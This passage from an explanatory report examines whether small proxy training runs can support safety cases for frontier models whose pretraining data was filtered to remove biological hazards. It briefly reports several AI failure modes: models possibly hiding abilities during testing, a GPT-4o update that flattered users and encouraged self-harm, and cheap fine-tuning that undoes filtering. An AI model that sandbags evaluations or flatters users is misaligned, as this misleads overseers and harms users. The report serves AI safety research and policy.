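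Hints need more care with a filtered model, because a hint on a knowledge question may supply the fact that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the baseline when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models would therefore shrink as the hints became fuller, so the developer would have to fit a separate curve to each series. The developer could test these curves by using the smaller filtered proxies to forecast the results of the largest one. Hints that explain the method but leave out the hazardous facts might work better.

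### When the data changes the link between loss and scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss may give the wrong test score if the relationship between loss and accuracy differs between filtered and unfiltered models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 model checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on test answers. Model size, training settings and even very different network designs had little effect on the relationship. Changing the training data shifted it substantially, and removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it slightly.

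A hazard filter is designed to break the relationship between general loss and score. It raises loss on forget-domain answers while leaving general loss almost unchanged, so general loss is useless for forecasting the filtered model's score. Loss on forget-domain text is a better predictor, but it can also mislead. A filtered model may give medical terms a low probability and still choose the right answer because it knows enough biology to reject the other options.

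In the worked example, suppose that the filtered models reach the halfway score at a loss of 0.38 above the minimum instead of 0.33. At a compute of 10⁶, the filtered model would then score 42 per cent instead of 32, with the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* limits its method to changes in the model because loss is a reliable proxy for capability only when the data stays fixed. The developer should fit the link between loss and score to filtered models alone, but those are the models most likely to score no better than chance.

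### The record of score forecasts

Forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that the average score over many tasks was predictable from loss, but left individual tasks to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores rose suddenly, fell as models improved, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. A hazard test is an individual task, so a predictable average is weak evidence that its score can be forecast.

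The same reanalysis shows that comparisons between datasets can depend on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on the C4 and RedPajama corpora followed the same curve on a test of everyday reasoning when loss was measured on one set of web text, but C4 looked much better when loss was measured on computer code. On another test, the choice of text reversed which corpus looked better. A developer should therefore check a forecast gap against more than one set of forget-domain text, such as research papers and forum posts.

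Krajewski and colleagues had more success by skipping loss and fitting scores directly to compute. They argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of both curves. After rescaling scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, they used

−log(score) = *A* / *C*^α.

They fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. The formula assumes that unlimited compute would produce a perfect score. This may be wrong for a filtered model, which might never learn some of the answers. Its curve would then need a lower ceiling, which would be hard to estimate from small runs.

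If the filtered and unfiltered forecasts each had an independent error of 2 points, the forecast gap would have an error of almost 3. That forecast would still be informative for gaps of 6 to 12 points, which O'Brien and colleagues measured, but nearly useless for an effect like the 2.9 points that Chen and colleagues measured at Anthropic.

More flexible methods may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to forecast scores from the training histories of public models. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. But a network trained on ordinary models may not forecast filtered ones well, since few public models come in filtered and unfiltered pairs.

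The successful forecasts also covered smaller increases in compute than a filter forecast would have to. The mathematics forecast with hints spanned a factor of 1,000, as did OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's average performance on programming problems, which Krajewski and colleagues describe. Grok 4 used about 22,000 times as much training compute as O'Brien and colleagues' 7B runs, and more than a million times as much as Rathi and Radford's largest model.

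### What post-training adds

Most proxy runs end with pretraining, but the models the public uses are trained further. Some of this training only teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. After Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23 to 66 per cent. A base model that scores near chance may therefore have learned more than its score suggests, in which case a curve fitted to base models would start from the wrong values.

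Post-training can also build new ability from what a model learned despite filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter models on non-viral mutation data, the filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins rose by about half, from 0.141 to 0.214. The gap to the unfiltered model, which had the same fine-tuning, narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09. A developer who used the pretraining results to predict the fine-tuned models would have been roughly right about the gap but would have badly underestimated the filtered model's capability. On a separate set of viral measurements, the filtered model recovered less, closing 33 per cent of its gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before fine-tuning.

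The number of attempts matters too. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of solving a programming problem at least once rose predictably with the number of tries, and faster in models trained with more compute. A filtered model that rarely succeeds on the first try could still be useful to someone who can check its answers quickly, as a programmer can by running the code. Checking a laboratory procedure is much slower and more expensive, so extra attempts would help less.

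To include post-training in a forecast, a developer would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same further training at every size and extrapolate from the resulting scores. Maiwald and colleagues ran their test on non-viral measurements at only one model size, 3 billion parameters, so their results provide no trend to extrapolate.

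## How much weight a safety case can place on small-scale evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and researchers have adapted the method to AI. A developer who has filtered a model's training data could cite small training runs in one. How much those runs should count depends on which step of the argument they support and what the developer will decide as a result.

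### How an inability argument works

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the main templates. It concerns cyberattacks, but a developer could follow the same steps for biological weapons. The template is for an inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. Hazard filters belong with inability arguments because they work by preventing the model from learning hazardous information.

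The developer starts from a broad claim, such as that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into claims narrow enough for evidence to settle. To do this, it lists the ways an attack could happen, specifying the attacker, method and target for each. It then chooses test tasks for each attack and estimates how well people with different levels of skill would do on them. If the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it does not help with the easiest attacks and is unlikely to help with harder ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer names capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system does not cross them.

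Substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as real attacks, with a claim about something similar, such as test tasks. The developer has to defend the similarity separately and list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

A safety case built on proxy runs needs a second substitution, with small models standing in for the large filtered one. Goemans and colleagues do not need this substitution because their template relies on tests of the finished model. They use trends across model sizes only for the side issue of whether a model might hide its abilities during testing. Fine-tuning should expose hidden abilities unless the model's capabilities have jumped suddenly, and a smooth trend is some evidence against such a jump.

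### The argument from proxy runs

A developer who relied on proxy runs would have to defend five premises:

1. The filter kept small models from learning the forget domain.
2. The trend across small models holds up to the size of the target run.
3. The tests stand for the real hazard.
4. Leaked documents do not change the picture in the target run.
5. Users cannot restore the missing knowledge cheaply.

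Proxy runs can support the first premise well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) judges research methods by four kinds of validity, and controlled experiments on small models do well on two. The filter is the only difference between the two models, so the result reflects a real effect of the filter (internal validity). Small models also take little compute to train, so the developer can train enough of them to average out chance variation (statistical validity). However, O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues did only one training run per filter at each size.

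König and colleagues consider the main weakness of proxy models to be external validity, meaning whether the result carries over to the target run. They point out that no number of proxy runs can settle this alone, because only a larger run can show whether the trend continues. One developer did accurately predict the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with 1,000 times less compute. But several studies have found that such trends hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, and a hazard filter changes the mix. A trend fitted to unfiltered models may therefore not describe filtered ones.

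The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance issued for public comment, describes the amount of data, compute and parameters as useful but imprecise guides to a model's capabilities, and their relationship to the risk of misuse as uncertain.

For the second premise, the developer also has to argue that the capability remaining in a filtered model of the target's size will stay below a stated level. A filtering gap that widens with scale does not establish inability, because filtered models also improve with scale.

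Small runs provide little support for the third premise, which is about the tests rather than the models. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting it with expert judgement and with experiments that measure how well people of known skill do on the tasks. Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody has yet built benchmarks that translate a protein model's scores into biological risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. For filtering, tests that understate the danger are more worrying, because a model may fail a closed-book test and still be able to look up the answers.

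Proxy runs with realistic leaks or planted facts partly support the fourth premise. They show what a small model learns from such documents, but not what a much larger one would learn.

The small runs done so far are mostly evidence against the fifth premise. Researchers who already had the removed data have restored filtered knowledge for less than $100 in computing. The average compute needed to undo filtering can also overstate the protection where it matters most. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model on proteins from dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOP, about a third of the figure given earlier for unclassified viruses and those that infect bacteria. The attacker may not need much skill either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert in biology who used Claude Code to undo the filtering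 of Evo 2, an open model of genomes. The premise is therefore plausible only when the removed data is hard to obtain.

### How doubts about the premises add up

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each combine into a large doubt about the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect for a seven-component fragment of the cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They expect that level of confidence to be very difficult to reach when a component involves a judgement about an uncertain future, as the second premise does.

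With five premises, the developer would need about 99 per cent confidence in each. If confidence in each were 90 per cent, multiplying would give 59 per cent for the whole argument. Multiplying assumes that the premises are independent. That is doubtful here, because if large models learned from leaks in an unexpected way, the trend would fail too. A more cautious method adds the doubts. Five doubts of 10 per cent add up to 50 per cent, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50 per cent however the premises are related.

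These figures measure confidence in the argument, so a model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails. Barrett and colleagues also note that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than one long chain of reasoning.

### Choosing filters and planning safeguards

A developer who only wants to choose between filters does not need most of this argument. The filter that works better at small scale must also work better at large scale, but testing the finished model can still reveal a wrong choice. Proxy runs are the best evidence available when the developer is choosing, because the target model does not exist yet.

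*Position* (2025) makes a broader case for small models, citing studies in which safety measures designed on small models also worked on larger ones. It proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it, trained on the same data and distilled from the larger model (trained to imitate it). Outside researchers could use the analog to study what a filter had left in. It could not help the developer choose that filter, because it could only be made after the frontier model was trained.

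Forecasting how much hazardous capability remains after filtering takes a stronger argument, but the forecast can be imprecise if the developer uses it for planning, such as deciding whether to prepare stronger safeguards before training ends. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, already calls for similar forecasts. Developers who sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

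The developer can also make a weaker claim to be more confident in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proxy runs justify 60 per cent confidence that the filtered model will score below 50 per cent on a hazard test, and 95 per cent confidence that it will score below 80 per cent. The weaker claim is enough if the model becomes dangerous only at 90 per cent. If it becomes dangerous at 60 per cent, the developer should prepare other safeguards, because the model could plausibly score that high.

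### Justifying release

By the time of release, the developer can test the finished model instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. The model has already learned whatever it was going to learn from documents the filter missed. The table illustrates the difference, using invented confidence levels and treating the premises as independent.

| Premise | Proxy runs alone | Tests of the finished model |
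|---|---|---|
| The filter worked in small models | 99% | not needed |
| The trend holds to the target size | 70% | not needed |
| The tests stand for the real hazard | 80% | 80% |
| Leaks do not change the picture | 80% | not needed |
| Users cannot restore the knowledge cheaply | 80% | 90% |
| Whole argument | about 35% | 72% |

The evidence for the last premise can be stronger because the developer can fine-tune the actual model to try to restore the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they based their case for release on how the fine-tuned model compared with other models rather than on forecasts from smaller ones. They accepted that the release might add some biological risk but concluded that it did not significantly advance what frontier models could already do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported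 such tests before release. They also warn that fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. Attackers can also merge models or remove parts of the network, and researchers do not yet know which attacks a thorough test must include.

The EU's Code likewise gives small-scale evidence a limited role. Developers may use information about similar models to identify risks, and they run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. But they must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. In many cases they are also expected to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A proxy run would not meet that standard if it left real doubt about the target model.

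One provision lets a developer rely on evidence from another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer need not arrange an independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The comparison depends partly on the two models having similar benchmark scores. A 7B proxy would score far lower than a frontier model, so it would be a poor match.

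Directly testing a filtered model does not show how much the filter contributed. If the model scores 40 per cent on a hazard test, it might have scored 80 per cent without the filter, or 42. The difference does not affect whether this model is safe to release, but it matters for the next one. If the filter caused the low score, it may help again, but if the model is not yet capable enough to score higher, more compute could soon take its successor past the danger level. Signatories of the Code also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, and one score from a filtered model cannot show whether the filter works.

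Evidence about the filter's contribution can come from pairs of filtered and unfiltered proxies, or from the imperfect baseline described earlier, a copy of the finished model trained on the removed text. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that this baseline could work. They fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on the removed viral proteins, using about 0.4 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. They then gave this model and the unfiltered one the same further training on measurements of mutations. The two models' average correlations on held-out viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other.

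A frontier developer would have no unfiltered model to use as a reference for when to stop training the copy, so the copy might end up with more knowledge than a true baseline would have. The developer would also have to guard or delete the copy.

### What would make proxy runs count for more

Proxy runs at a single size cannot show a trend, so a developer needs filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, with more than one training run at each of the largest sizes. The runs should use the same filter that will be used on the real corpus, with the mistakes it will make there. The safety case should also report how much text the filter removed and what kinds of document it missed. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit even the amount of data filtered, which makes it hard to explain why filtering worked in one model and not in another.

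The developer should record the forecast before the target run begins, including the test, the form of the curve, the expected range and the results that would count as a failure. Otherwise the developer could try several curves afterwards and report the one that fits best. The target run, which is happening anyway, then checks the forecast of remaining capability, but not the forecast of the filtering gap. Over several generations of models, these checks would show how far to trust the method. Goemans and colleagues mention the related idea of "prediction evals", which measure how well someone can forecast test results under untested conditions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in the case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

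A check at an intermediate size would add the most, because it tests the second premise directly. Suppose the largest proxies used 10²² FLOP and the target run will use 5 × 10²⁶. The developer forecasts that a filtered model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will score 35 per cent on a hazard test, then trains one, and it scores 41. The forecast missed by 6 points over two orders of magnitude, or 3 points per order of magnitude. The developer refits the curve, which now predicts a score of 60 per cent for the target. The target is another 2.7 orders of magnitude larger, so a miss at the same rate would be about 8 points.

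If the model becomes dangerous at a score of 75 per cent, the forecast leaves a margin of 15 points, nearly twice the likely miss of 8 points. A developer who had decided in advance to require at least twice the likely miss, or 16 points, would narrowly have to reject the case. Without such a rule, the developer would be tempted to accept 15 points as close enough. The true uncertainty is larger than 8 points, because that figure depends on one check and scores can rise faster in the steep part of the curve.

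The check would involve training a filtered and an unfiltered model with 10²⁴ FLOP each, which together is 0.4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters. The developer would still have to extrapolate across the last 2.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, compared with 4.7 without the check.

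### Filtering as one safeguard among several

The case for accepting weak evidence is that a filter need not be the only safeguard. Suppose that 2 per cent of attempts to misuse a closed model get past its other safeguards, and that an unfiltered model would then give real help half the time, so 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If a working filter would halve how often the model gives real help, but the developer thinks there is only an even chance that it works at full scale, the expected success rate still falls from 1 to 0.75 per cent. A cheap filter that did little damage to the retain domain would be worth adding on that evidence.

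The argument is weaker if the filter also removes a lot of useful material. Anthropic decided against filtering for biological and chemical weapons partly because it expected an effective filter to remove too much useful science. In such cases, the developer has to use weak evidence of a benefit to justify a loss it can measure quite well.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a filter and a classifier that screens conversations each miss 5 per cent of hazardous topics, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of topics get past both. But a developer might build both from the same definition of hazardous text and the same labelled examples. If both safeguards then miss the same topics, such as those written about mainly in one language, 5 per cent get past both, or 20 times as many. Proxy runs cannot reveal this overlap, because they test only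 the filter. To measure it, the developer would have to run the documents that the filter missed through the classifier.

Another danger is that the developer will relax other safeguards because of a weakly supported filter. The evidence for those safeguards may also be weak, since the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. The EU's Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully. On that principle, weak evidence can justify adding a filter but not loosening another safeguard.

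### Open-weight release

Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of the other safeguards that support the filter. Users can switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can neither monitor how they use the model nor withdraw it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Goemans and colleagues' safety case template relies partly on monitoring for new kinds of attack and taking the model offline if necessary. They say a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because the developer cannot respond that way.

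The fifth premise therefore matters most for open-weight models, and it also has the most evidence against it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Maiwald and colleagues, whose protein experiments the institute describes, conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that could undo the filter. They add that undoing the filter took more resources as their models grew, so it could plausibly become a real obstacle in much larger models.

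Whether weak evidence is acceptable depends on what the developer would do without the filter. A developer who will release the weights anyway should usually filter, since even a modest effect helps. But if the developer would release the weights only with the filter, they are relying on it completely, and proxy runs are too weak to justify that. They could delay the decision by first offering the model through a service that lets users fine-tune it under supervision. Casper and colleagues describe this kind of staged release as a way to watch for unexpected uses while the developer can still change course.

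A safety case for a small open-weight model does not have to extrapolate from smaller training runs. Many specialised biological models are no larger than the ones in these experiments, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer releasing a 7-billion-parameter model can train an unfiltered baseline of the same size, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and measure both the filtering gap and the remaining capability directly.
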